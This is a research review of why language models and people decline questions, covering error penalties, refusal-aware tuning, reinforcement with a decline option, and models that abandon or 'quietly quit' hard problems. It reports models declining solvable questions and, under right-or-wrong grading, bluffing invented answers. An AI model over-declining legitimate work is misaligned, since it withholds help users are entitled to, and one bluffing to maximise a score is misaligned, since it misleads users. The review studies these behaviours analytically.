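Both the penalty test and Kumaran and colleagues' experiments included GPT-4o, so comparing its decline rates gives some idea of how much the instructions matter.

| Questions | Instructions to GPT-4o | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | "I don't know" listed, with or without a penalty | 0% |
| GPQA | "I don't know" listed, no penalty | 4.9% |
| GPQA | "I don't know" listed, 100 points off for a mistake | 20.8% |
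| Short factual questions | Choose "5" if no answer is clearly correct; some questions may have none | 56.6% |

Some of the variation comes from the questions, since the same penalty had no effect on MedQA and a clear effect on GPQA. Some may also come from whether the models could reason before answering. Mohamadi and colleagues let the models think step by step, whereas GPT-4o had to answer the short factual questions immediately. A model may be more confident in an answer after writing a long argument for it.

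The instructions also set different conditions for declining. In the mathematics prompts, Mohamadi and colleagues told the models that they could say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The plain instruction that Zong and colleagues used told models to decline whenever they were uncertain. A model that is 60% sure of an answer may give it under the first instruction, but the second tells it to decline because it is clearly uncertain. That could help to explain why GPT-5 mini declined 71% of the questions.

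Penalties add a step, because the model has to convert the points into a threshold before applying it. That step can't be the whole problem, since DeepSeek-V3 worked out that declining was safest and answered anyway, and the small models in Moon's experiment responded far more to the line naming "I abstain" than to the stated threshold. Models seem to respond more reliably to a description of when to decline, or to a sign that declining is welcome, than to the size of a penalty or threshold.

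Of these instructions, the warning that some questions might have no correct answer is the most similar to a strong filter. Both suggest that the task is harder than it looks, and both coincide with high rates of declining. But Kumaran and colleagues introduced the warning together with the option to decline, so its separate effect is unknown. That effect could be measured by giving GPT-4o the same questions and fifth option without the warning.

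## Penalties for wrong answers: caution learned in training

Announcing a penalty for mistakes often has little effect on how much a model declines. A penalty that has shaped a person's habits or a model's training could have a much larger effect. It could also make the person or model cautious when mistakes aren't penalized.

### Workers who have learned to avoid mistakes

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small paid tasks, such as labelling pictures or filling in questionnaires. Whoever posts a task can reject careless work and not pay for it, and workers with many rejections lose access to other tasks. Questionnaires often include attention checks, such as an item that tells people to tick a particular box.

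Adam Brown and Jeremy Pope repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment with these workers in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*. Encouraging people to guess revealed no hidden knowledge on two ordinary survey platforms, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys. It did on Mechanical Turk, so at least some of these workers had been declining questions they could answer.

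Brown and Pope think attention checks and similar controls have conditioned these workers to avoid errors. The quiz had no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing could not hurt, but a worker used to losing money over mistakes might still decline when 70% sure. But Brown and Pope did not vary the workers' past experience. The workers may differ from other respondents in other ways, and some may have looked up answers once the instructions pushed them to give one. Comparing new workers with experienced ones, or assuring a random half that mistakes could not affect their pay, would test the explanation more directly.

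### Exams that deduct points

Exam candidates face an explicit penalty for wrong answers and have often received bad advice about it. Early instructions told them not to guess if they were unsure. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that candidates who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able candidates who followed it. Suppose a candidate can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the remaining three. On average, five guesses will be right and ten wrong, so the candidate will gain 1⅔ points if each mistake loses a third of a point. By 1988, most instructions encouraged candidates to guess whenever they could rule out an option.

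Frary summarises studies with conflicting findings on how much knowledge candidates withhold. In 1977, Cross and Frary found that candidates did better than chance on questions they had left blank, and that the gain was related to personality. Rowley and Traub's results from the same year suggest that candidates do so even on questions where they believe they know nothing. In 1984, Angoff and Schrader compared large, equivalent groups of candidates and found no reason to expect better-than-chance results. Albanese then reanalysed their study and estimated above-chance success in one phase.

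The studies' designs may explain some of the disagreement. Cross and Frary tested the same candidates under both sets of instructions, so the candidates had a second attempt at each question, whereas Angoff and Schrader compared separate groups.

Muijtjens, Mameren and colleagues (1999) also gave people a second attempt in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*. Medical students at Maastricht University took two true/false tests scored as right answers minus wrong ones. They could first answer "don't know", but then had to change each "don't know" to "true" or "false". These replacements were right 4.5% and 5.9% more often than random guesses would be. If those are percentage points, h was about 0.09 and 0.12, and since λ was 1, the students would have gained about a tenth of a point per declined question by answering.

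Dutch medical schools later provided a much larger comparison. Their 200-question progress test penalised wrong answers and let students choose a question mark, worth zero, instead of answering. The schools then replaced it with a test that adjusts its difficulty to each student and has no option to decline. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 5,914 students who had taken both tests.

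Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had declined more questions generally did better on the new one. First-year students who had declined one standard deviation more questions scored, on average, 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. This difference shrank steadily to 0.22 by the fifth year.

An example shows why this suggests hidden knowledge. Suppose one student gets 100 questions right and 60 wrong and declines 40, while another gets 85 right and 15 wrong and declines 100. If each mistake loses a third of a point, both score 80. Answering the declined questions would add nothing on average to the first student's score if that student knows nothing about them, but it would add 20 points to the second student's score if that student can get 40% of them right.

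However, the students took most of the new tests after the old ones, and nobody assigned them to be cautious. Cautious students may also have studied more between tests. Van Wijk and colleagues had expected the largest effect among junior students, who use the option more and have had less practice with it. But the effect varied considerably between student groups, and in the fifth year one analysis found the opposite effect.

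Penalties can still make scores more consistent. *The don't know option in progress testing* (2015) found a reliability of 0.74 for penalised scores and 0.62 for a simple count of right answers. Use of the "don't know" option, together with its interaction with gender, explained 8% of the variation in penalised scores. Some of the extra consistency could come from caution itself, because a student reluctant to guess on one question will probably be reluctant on the next.

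Students may respond differently to two scoring rules that look equivalent. An exam with four options per question can deduct a third of a point for a wrong answer, or it can give a quarter of a point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. Under both rules, a student who wants the highest average score does best to answer only when their chance of being right is above 0.25. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two rules are not equivalent for students who are averse to risk.

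For example, suppose a student values x points at 1 − e^(−x), so that each extra point adds less than the one before. With the deduction, answering is worth the risk if

p(1 − e^(−1)) + (1 − p)(1 − e^(1/3)) > 0,

which gives a threshold of about 0.38. With the reward for a blank, answering has to beat 1 − e^(−1/4), and the threshold is 0.35. The same student therefore leaves more questions blank when the exam deducts points. A field experiment with real exams, described in the same work, found differences between the rules that fit this account. The number of blanks also depended on knowledge and gender.

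Caution can help candidates who have false beliefs. Frary points out that someone who wrongly rules out the correct option can only lose points by guessing among the others. The same habit of declining lowers the scores of well-informed candidates.

### Grading that gives nothing for declining

Language models mostly learn without a penalty for wrong answers. In one common kind of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Most public tests of models use the same scoring.

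In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes. A decline always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. A model that is 10% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions scores about 100 points by guessing and none by declining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded replies only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to rate "I don't know" lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

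Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. People also bluff in exams, but they learn outside exams that inventing a birthday is embarrassing. The researchers argue that models, by contrast, are always in "test-taking" mode.

The proof applies to a model that maximises its benchmark score. A benchmark does not train a model by itself, so the argument also requires developers to choose training methods that raise benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. If the argument is right, ordinary training should produce too few declines, and over-declining would come from whatever developers add to correct this.

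### Training on "I don't know" examples

One such correction is refusal-aware tuning. *R-Tuning* (2023) popularised a version with two stages. Developers first ask the model a large set of questions and check its answers. They then replace the answers to the questions it got wrong with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the method to models that consult retrieved documents before answering.

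*R-Tuning* tested three open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. After tuning, they were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinarily tuned models were on all the questions, but that comparison favours any model that skips hard questions. It is more informative that the original models also did well on the questions the tuned models chose to answer, so the tuned models had picked questions within their knowledge. This does not show how many of the declined questions the tuned models could have answered.

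Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that the method can greatly reduce the number of right answers. The share of right answers fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine.

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that very similar questions get opposite labels. If a model can name the capital of one small country but not of its neighbour, it is trained to answer one question and decline the other. A model that represents the two questions in almost the same way cannot easily learn to treat them differently, and may decline both. Many of the questions labelled "I don't know" did have internal representations very close to that of a question labelled with an ordinary answer.

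Chance can create the same conflict. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and developers check only one answer, the question gets the label "I don't know" 40% of the time. Checking several answers reduces this problem, but developers still have to choose a cutoff.

The second proposed cause is that the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay fixed. To show this, Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the probability the model gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. Any increase counted, though, so many of these questions may have remained too hard. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the share that improved was between 12% and 23%, depending on the amount of tuning.

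The mix of training examples could be a third cause. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, although Llama-3-8B originally got about two thirds of the questions right on both TriviaQA and MMLU. A model that cannot tell which questions it knows would learn from this mix that "I don't know" is usually the expected reply. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for other ratios.

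Their own method, CRaFT, is designed to remove the conflicting examples. It drops questions on which the model improves during the brief tuning, then keeps the ordinary answers the model was most certain about and the "I don't know" examples it was least certain about. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B in percentages, with declines calculated by subtraction.

| | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | MMLU: right | Wrong | Declined |
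|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| Tuned on ordinary answers | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |

Over-declining explains only part of the loss on TriviaQA, and more than half may come from fine-tuning itself. Refusal-aware tuning lowered the share of right answers by 21.4 points, while tuning on ordinary answers, with no "I don't know" examples, lowered it by 11.8 points.

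CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a remedy for over-declining, produced fewer right answers than the simpler method in seven of their eight comparisons. It also produced fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight, and they judged it better on a combined score. That score works out to the percentage right minus a penalty, which is the percentage wrong times the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. The ratio is about 2 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU.

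CRaFT made the models more cautious. Compared with the simpler method, it reduced right answers on MMLU by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. This is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the reward for a right one.

### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning lets developers set the penalty for a wrong answer explicitly, because they choose how many points each outcome earns, whereas fine-tuning on examples has no such setting. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule with an error penalty as its reward, so λ sets how much worse a mistake scores than a decline.

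The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out which of five to seven islanders were knights. Each puzzle has 32 to 128 possible answers, so guessing rarely succeeds. They trained separate copies of the model with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

The copy trained without a penalty almost never declined. It got about 84% of new puzzles right and 16% wrong. The copy trained with λ = 1 got 77.5% right, declined 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong. Compared with the copy trained without a penalty, its share of right answers was about 6 points lower and its share of errors about 13 points lower. It declined mostly hard puzzles, as did the copies trained with λ = 2 and λ = 5.

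With λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into the 312-step training run. By step 300 it declined only about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer, rather than losing the ability to solve puzzles.

The scoring helps to explain the initial caution. Before training, the model ran past the length limit on about a quarter of the easy puzzles, and at λ = 10 it lost 5 points for each overlong reply. Suppose it got 60% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. Its average score would be 0.6 − 1.5 − 1.25, or −2.15 points per puzzle, so it could do much better by declining them all. Answering became worthwhile again once the model made fewer mistakes and wrote shorter replies.

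The model could recover because it still answered occasionally. The training method generates eight replies to each puzzle and compares their scores. If each reply has a 97% chance of being a decline, about 22% of puzzles still get at least one answer. A right answer scores higher than a decline, so training makes the model more likely to answer that kind of puzzle.

If all eight replies are declines, they all score 0, and the model gets no sign that answering could be better. This may be what happened at λ = 20, where the model ended up declining everything. (One caption in the appendix suggests that it still answered some puzzles, so the collapse may not have been total.)

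This collapse made the λ = 20 model more cautious than its reward justified. At λ = 20, a model should answer only when it is more than about 95% sure, but it could have been that sure on many puzzles. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, whereas declining every puzzle would have scored 0.

### Right answers lost and errors avoided

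Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each version 16 times on 2,538 other problems. The last three columns below compare each version with the one trained without a penalty. All figures except the penalties are percentages or percentage points.

| λ in training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Error penalty at which the trade breaks even |
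|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | | | |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 2.95 |

The smallest penalty has by far the best ratio of errors avoided to right answers lost. If the original model had declined 6.1% of its replies at random, it would have lost 5.4 points of right answers and avoided only 0.7 points of errors. The λ = 1 model did almost the reverse. About 1.4 points of its improvement came from fewer replies in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as errors, but the rest suggests it was good at choosing which problems to decline.

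The λ = 10 model was worse at choosing which questions to decline. It lost 26 points of right answers and avoided 9 points of errors, while declining at random at the same rate would have lost about 30 and avoided about 4. Its break-even penalty of 2.95 overstates its usefulness, because it is measured only against the model trained without a penalty. Compared with the λ = 5 model, the λ = 10 model lost another 19 points of right answers to avoid another 2.5 points of errors, so it is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 7.6.

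The model trained with a given penalty is therefore not always the best one to use when errors carry that penalty. On these figures, the λ = 1 model scores highest for any error penalty between about 0.2 and 5.7, and the λ = 2 model is never the best. Mohamadi and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

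The researchers looked at how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems the cautious models had declined. It correctly answered 33.6% of the problems the λ = 1 model declined and 75.2% of those the λ = 10 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. Because these answers are hard to guess, the percentages for declined problems are close to h.

By the usual definition, the λ = 10 model over-declined on a large scale. But if a wrong answer loses 10 points, answering every problem it declined, with 75.2% right and 24.6% wrong, would lose about 1.7 points per problem. Declining them all was better than answering them all, though a model that could pick out the safest ones to answer would do better still.

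A model trained to be cautious can also face problems where mistakes are penalized less, as Mechanical Turk workers may when they take a harmless quiz. With an error penalty of 1, the λ = 10 model scores about 0.62 points per problem, while the λ = 1 model scores 0.82. The quiz and the mathematics problems are very different, but in both cases the loss comes from applying a threshold learned elsewhere.

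A single model that adjusts its caution to a stated penalty would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by choosing λ at random from the same five values for each training problem and including it in the prompt. The model declined more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with the average penalty, 3.6. A model can get most of the available reward by ignoring the stated penalty and learning one level of caution that works reasonably well on average.

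Another option is to train a model to state its confidence and use an external rule to choose which answers to give. On MATH, this did about as well as Reinforced Hesitation when wrong answers carried no penalty, but it fell behind as the penalty rose. At λ = 10, it gave 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong answers, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained with that penalty. In Moon's experiment, an external rule had selected questions better than small models did. Training a model directly on the penalty may reverse that result, at least for mathematics.

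Other researchers adjust the reward for declining instead of the penalty. With one point for a right answer and one point off for a wrong answer, a reward of r for declining sets the same threshold for answering as a penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). In 2026, Abha Jha and colleagues used values of r from −0.95 to 0.3. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that these correspond to λ between 0.03 and 1.86, below the penalties at which their own models became extremely cautious.

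### Penalties on questions of fact

A model can often solve a puzzle by reasoning for longer, but medical facts are harder to work out this way. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA and tested it on 4,183 others. When trained without a penalty for wrong answers, it got about half of the test questions right. The table again uses percentages.

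| λ in training | Answered | Right, of those answered | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 |

With λ = 1, the model gave about 18 points fewer right answers and about 28 points fewer wrong ones. The loss and the gain balance when the penalty for a mistake is about 0.65 points, almost four times the figure for the λ = 1 model on MATH. The model trained without a penalty was right on 37.6% of the questions that the λ = 1 model usually declined. Since each question had four options, h is about 0.17, so most of these declines were on questions that it could only guess at.

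With λ = 10, the model declined 99.6% of the questions. This was better justified than the similar collapse on the logic puzzles, because at that penalty answering beats declining only above 90.9% accuracy. Even the λ = 5 model, which answered 7% of the questions, reached only 87.0%. A few questions may still have been safe enough to answer, but the model had much less to gain by finding them.

In the same experiment, the model declined far more often after training with a penalty than when it was only told about one. Before any penalty training, the researchers told the model it would lose 1 point or 5 points for a mistake, and it declined 6.6% and 5.9% of the questions, respectively. After training with those penalties, it declined about 46% and 93%. The model had the same options and similar instructions throughout, so the increase must come mainly from training.

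### Declining by default

A model can learn to decline questions without estimating its chance of being right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic searched the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features linked to being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, and features linked to familiar names suppressed them.

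When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered "basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declined. Lindsey and colleagues then activated the features for a known answer while the model processed the question about Batkin, and it made up an answer. This is evidence that the features help control whether the model declines and are not merely correlated with it.

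However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to the question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default of declining, even though the model did not know the answer. Conversely, an unfamiliar name could leave the default on when the model knows enough to answer.

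The finding does not show which part of training produced this default, and it comes from a small number of prompts to one model. To separate familiarity from caution about errors, researchers could give a model all the facts it needs to answer a question and vary only whether the person in it has a famous or an invented name. If the model declines more often for the invented name but is just as accurate when forced to answer, the default is causing over-declining.

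## Hard questions, long questions and limited effort in models

Language models don't tire over a series of questions the way people seem to in long interviews. But models trained to avoid mistakes often decline a hard problem, writing that it is taking too long. Whether it is fair to call such a model "lazy" depends on what makes it stop.

A model may decline hard problems more often because it gets them wrong more often. Once its chance of being right falls below the answer threshold, declining is the better choice. It may instead have learned to say "I don't know" to problems that look difficult, including ones it could solve. The model would be lazy in the ordinary sense only if it stopped because more reasoning had some disadvantage for it.

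The logic puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues used for training don't let us tell these explanations apart. The researchers labelled puzzles easy or hard by how complicated the islanders' statements were. An islander in an easy puzzle might call a neighbour a knave, while one in a hard puzzle might put two "if and only if" clauses inside a longer "if". With five islanders, both kinds of puzzle have 32 possible answers, but the hard statements take more steps to check, allow more mistakes and are easy to recognise at a glance. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 points declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles and at most 15% of the easy ones. That pattern fits all the explanations, as does the rise in declines with proof length in Ling and colleagues' experiment.

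### "This is taking too long"

Mohamadi and colleagues sorted 44 of their models' declines by the reason the model wrote. In 59% of them, the model mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". In another 23%, it described the puzzle as too hard. It declined after a contradiction in its reasoning in 14%, and mentioned the number of cases to check in 5%. The models used similar wording whether they would probably have got the puzzle wrong or were declining one that less cautious models often solved.

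The instructions may have suggested these reasons. They told the models to write "I don't know" if they weren't confident, if the puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if they couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A model that declines for some other reason could still repeat one of the reasons in the instructions.

The limit was real, though. Before training, replies averaged over 3,000 tokens, and 90% of those to hard puzzles ran into the cut-off at 4,096. An overlong reply lost one and a half times as many points as a wrong answer. Let q be the chance that a model runs over the limit if it continues, and p its chance of being right if it finishes. Continuing is then worth

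(1 − q)[p − λ(1 − p)] − 1.5λq.

If a model is 95% sure of finishing with the right answer, continuing is better than declining when q is below 37.5% at λ = 1, or below about 3% at λ = 10. A model close to the limit could therefore have good reason to decline a puzzle it would probably solve with more tokens. But using more tokens carries no penalty until the model reaches the limit.

Remarks about time were most common at λ = 1 and λ = 2, while claims that the puzzle was too hard were more common at λ = 10. If the deadline explained the wording, remarks about time should have been most common at λ = 10, where the penalty for running over was largest. The sample is small, and replies became shorter during training, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the deadline. But it suggests that a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it declined.

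Mohamadi and colleagues also report that phrases like "I'm stuck" never appear in models trained without a penalty, but in one of their examples such a model wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer. On that puzzle, it was right in 40.6% of attempts and wrong in 48.4%. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 was wrong in only 7.8% of attempts and declined in 70.3%, which leaves about 22% right. If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, the average score is −0.08 for the first model and 0.14 for the second, so declining helped even though it lost some right answers.

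On other puzzles, it is hard to tell whether a decline was wasteful. The λ = 10 model always declined two puzzles that the model trained without a penalty solved in 87.5% and 85.9% of attempts. But the answer threshold at λ = 10 is 90.9%, so answering them would lose points on average if the remaining attempts were wrong. The λ = 10 model also declined 69% to 78% of its attempts at three puzzles that the other model solved at least 98% of the time. On one of these, it followed the same reasoning as the other model but stopped one step before the solution, citing time and complexity. If it could have taken that step as reliably as the other model, declining was a mistake, but the cause may have been misplaced caution rather than a tendency to save tokens.

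### Laziness as a name for over-declining

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, use "laziness" to mean saying "I don't know" too often. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B with a form of refusal-aware tuning. They kept each wrong solution and added an apology saying that it might contain mistakes, instead of replacing the solution with "I don't know". The tuned model declined 67.9% of problems in the MATH competition set. But its training examples contained complete attempts, so the tuning did not train it to save effort.

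Their remedy, Auto-CEI, pays the model for reasoning longer before it declines. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A decline after n steps of reasoning earns

r = (1 − e^(−k(n − m)))/(1 + e^(−k(n − m))).

Here m starts at the average number of steps, and k is set so that a decline two standard deviations later than m scores 0.9. A decline after the average number of steps therefore scores 0. A decline one standard deviation earlier scores about -0.63, and one standard deviation later, about 0.63.

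Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p is above (1 + r)/2. That threshold is about 0.19 after unusually short reasoning (one standard deviation below average), 0.50 after average reasoning, and 0.81 after unusually long reasoning. Declining therefore earns more reward after longer reasoning, the opposite of a penalty for effort. This could also encourage padding, because the formula counts steps whether or not they are useful.

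The model generates solutions, trains on a selection of them weighted towards high rewards, and repeats the process. The method then adjusts m to best balance accuracy on answered problems with the share of problems answered. The table shows MATH results as percentages, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary solutions | 38.7 | 61.3 | 0 |
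| Refusal-aware tuning | 19.5 | 12.6 | 67.9 |
| Auto-CEI with m fixed | 27.1 | 25.0 | 47.9 |
| Auto-CEI | 35.6 | 28.4 | 36.1 |

Auto-CEI gave 16.1 points more right answers than refusal-aware tuning, but also 15.7 points more wrong ones. It scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.02 times the credit for a right one, so the "lazy" model is better when the penalty is well above that. Auto-CEI did better on Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, where right answers rose from 38.5% to 74.8% and wrong ones only from 4.0% to 6.9%. Much of that gain probably came from practice, since repeated training on the model's own correct solutions, with no declining, reached 71.0% right answers.

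Adjusting m is the part of the method most directly related to effort. On MATH, it lowered declines by 11.8 points, and about 70% of the additional answers were right. Demanding more reasoning can evidently recover answers, but this doesn't show that the earlier declines happened because reasoning takes effort.

### Giving up on hard problems

Token counts offer more direct evidence of models cutting their work short. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, on a series of puzzles. As the puzzles grew harder, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini used more tokens up to a point, then fewer, although they were far from their token limits.

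*RELIC* (2025) found the same pattern when models had to decide whether strings belonged to a language defined in the prompt. The models could describe a sound method and apply it to simple cases, but increasingly turned to shallow guesses on harder ones, which *RELIC* calls "quiet quitting".

Some newer models also write less when they fail at harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at problems on four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, average length fell from 101,700 to 73,900 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens, and the researchers' simplest interpretation is that they abandoned individual approaches sooner. Across all attempts, however, Kimi K2.6 used slightly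 more tokens on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

These results resemble satisficing more closely than most declines do, because the models stopped when they still had room to continue. But the models in *RELIC* ended with a guess instead of declining, so a decline rate could miss this behaviour entirely. Stopping sooner on a hopeless problem can also be sensible, even when tokens are free.

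Token counts are also an uncertain measure of effort. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) mapped the steps in models' reasoning and found essentially no correlation between the number of tokens and how efficiently the reasoning led to its conclusion (r = −0.05). GPT-5 was the most accurate model and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most.

A token limit can also make a model appear to lack effort. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small reasoning models chose bids in simulated auctions. Four of them lost value mainly because a token cap cut them off before they had evaluated every option. When allowed up to 4,096 tokens, they stopped on their own after a median of 980 to 1,390 tokens and recovered 99% to 100% of the lost value.

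### When a long attempt is a bad sign

A model that declines because an attempt is "taking too long" may be responding to evidence that its answer is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers from 25 models, excluding answers cut off by a limit. Wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones. GPT-5's wrong answers averaged 11,856 tokens and its right answers 6,370. This also counts against the idea that models generally fail because they give up early, although failed attempts can still get shorter as problems become too hard for the model to solve.

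Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right, and that 20% of its right attempts and 60% of its wrong ones run past 10,000 tokens. Only 57% of the attempts that run that long are right. With λ = 2, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 67%, so it should start every problem but decline once it passes 10,000 tokens. It would then decline the problems it had worked on longest, even if there were no penalty for using tokens.

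The stopping rule that Davidov and colleagues analysed works on the same principle. They trained a small additional network to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the chance that an unfinished attempt would end in a right answer. Without the rule, the small model Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the alternatives they tested. Per 100 problems, the rule leaves about 6 right answers instead of 16, and about 4 wrong ones instead of 84. This improves the score whenever the error penalty is above about 0.12.

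Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use a program that tracks how often 102 phrases that suggest trouble, such as "impossible to determine", appear in a model's text. The program stops the model when the phrases become too frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on answerable questions and record the highest frequency reached in each attempt. With 100 attempts and a target of at most 5% false stops, the limit is the 96th-lowest of those values.

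The 5% is an average over answerable questions like those used to set the limit, so the rate of false stops can be much higher on hard questions. If all the false stops fell on the hardest tenth, the rule could stop half of that tenth and still meet its target.

A model can stop reasoning early and still answer. *Settle* (2026) trained a model to do this, and it used 40.4% fewer tokens than one trained with a simpler method, with no clear loss of accuracy. Some of what a model writes is unnecessary, so using fewer tokens isn't by itself a sign of too little effort.

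### More reasoning and fewer correct declines

Training a model to reason more might reduce declining that is meant to avoid work, but it can also make the model answer questions it should decline. *AbstentionBench* contains over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription depends on an unstated weight. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced correct declines on these questions by an average of 24%. The models also declined less often on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that such training emphasises.

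Raising the token limit from 512 to 4,096 helped one of the models, s1.1, solve more answerable problems. But its correct declines didn't become more frequent on one set of mathematics problems with missing information, and they became less frequent on another. Results for o1's "reasoning effort" setting were mixed. While reasoning, the models often expressed doubt, but then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer.

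Tsvilodub and colleagues found similar behaviour in four smaller reasoning models, which averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. In their wider comparison, models typically detected within the first quarter of their reasoning that something was missing, but continued anyway, doing more work than these questions needed. People in the same study spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

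This evidence concerns questions that models should have declined, so it doesn't rule out that they also decline too many solvable problems. It also doesn't show that effort itself does the harm. Training for reasoning may be the cause instead, since it usually gives no credit for declining. The test with different token limits partly avoids this problem because it used the same trained model throughout.

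Training can also create a link between short reasoning and declining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models reasoned much more briefly after training on problems with missing information. The researchers suggest that the models partly associated short reasoning with successful declining. Such a model could decline a solvable problem after little reasoning because it resembles an unanswerable one, which could look like a lack of effort. To discourage declining solvable questions, the researchers' own method deducts a point for it, while a wrong answer scores 0.

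### Charging for tokens

Developers sometimes penalize long reasoning during training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a review of ways to shorten reasoning, describes these length penalties as a primary method. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out a common design, in which a right answer of L tokens receives a reward of 1 − γL, where γ is a small penalty per token, and any other response receives 0.

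Declining is never the best choice here, just as under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, as long as the penalty for tokens used stays below 1 point. The model scores best by answering briefly, perhaps with a quick guess. A token penalty can favour declining only if it applies to every reply and a wrong answer scores less than a decline.

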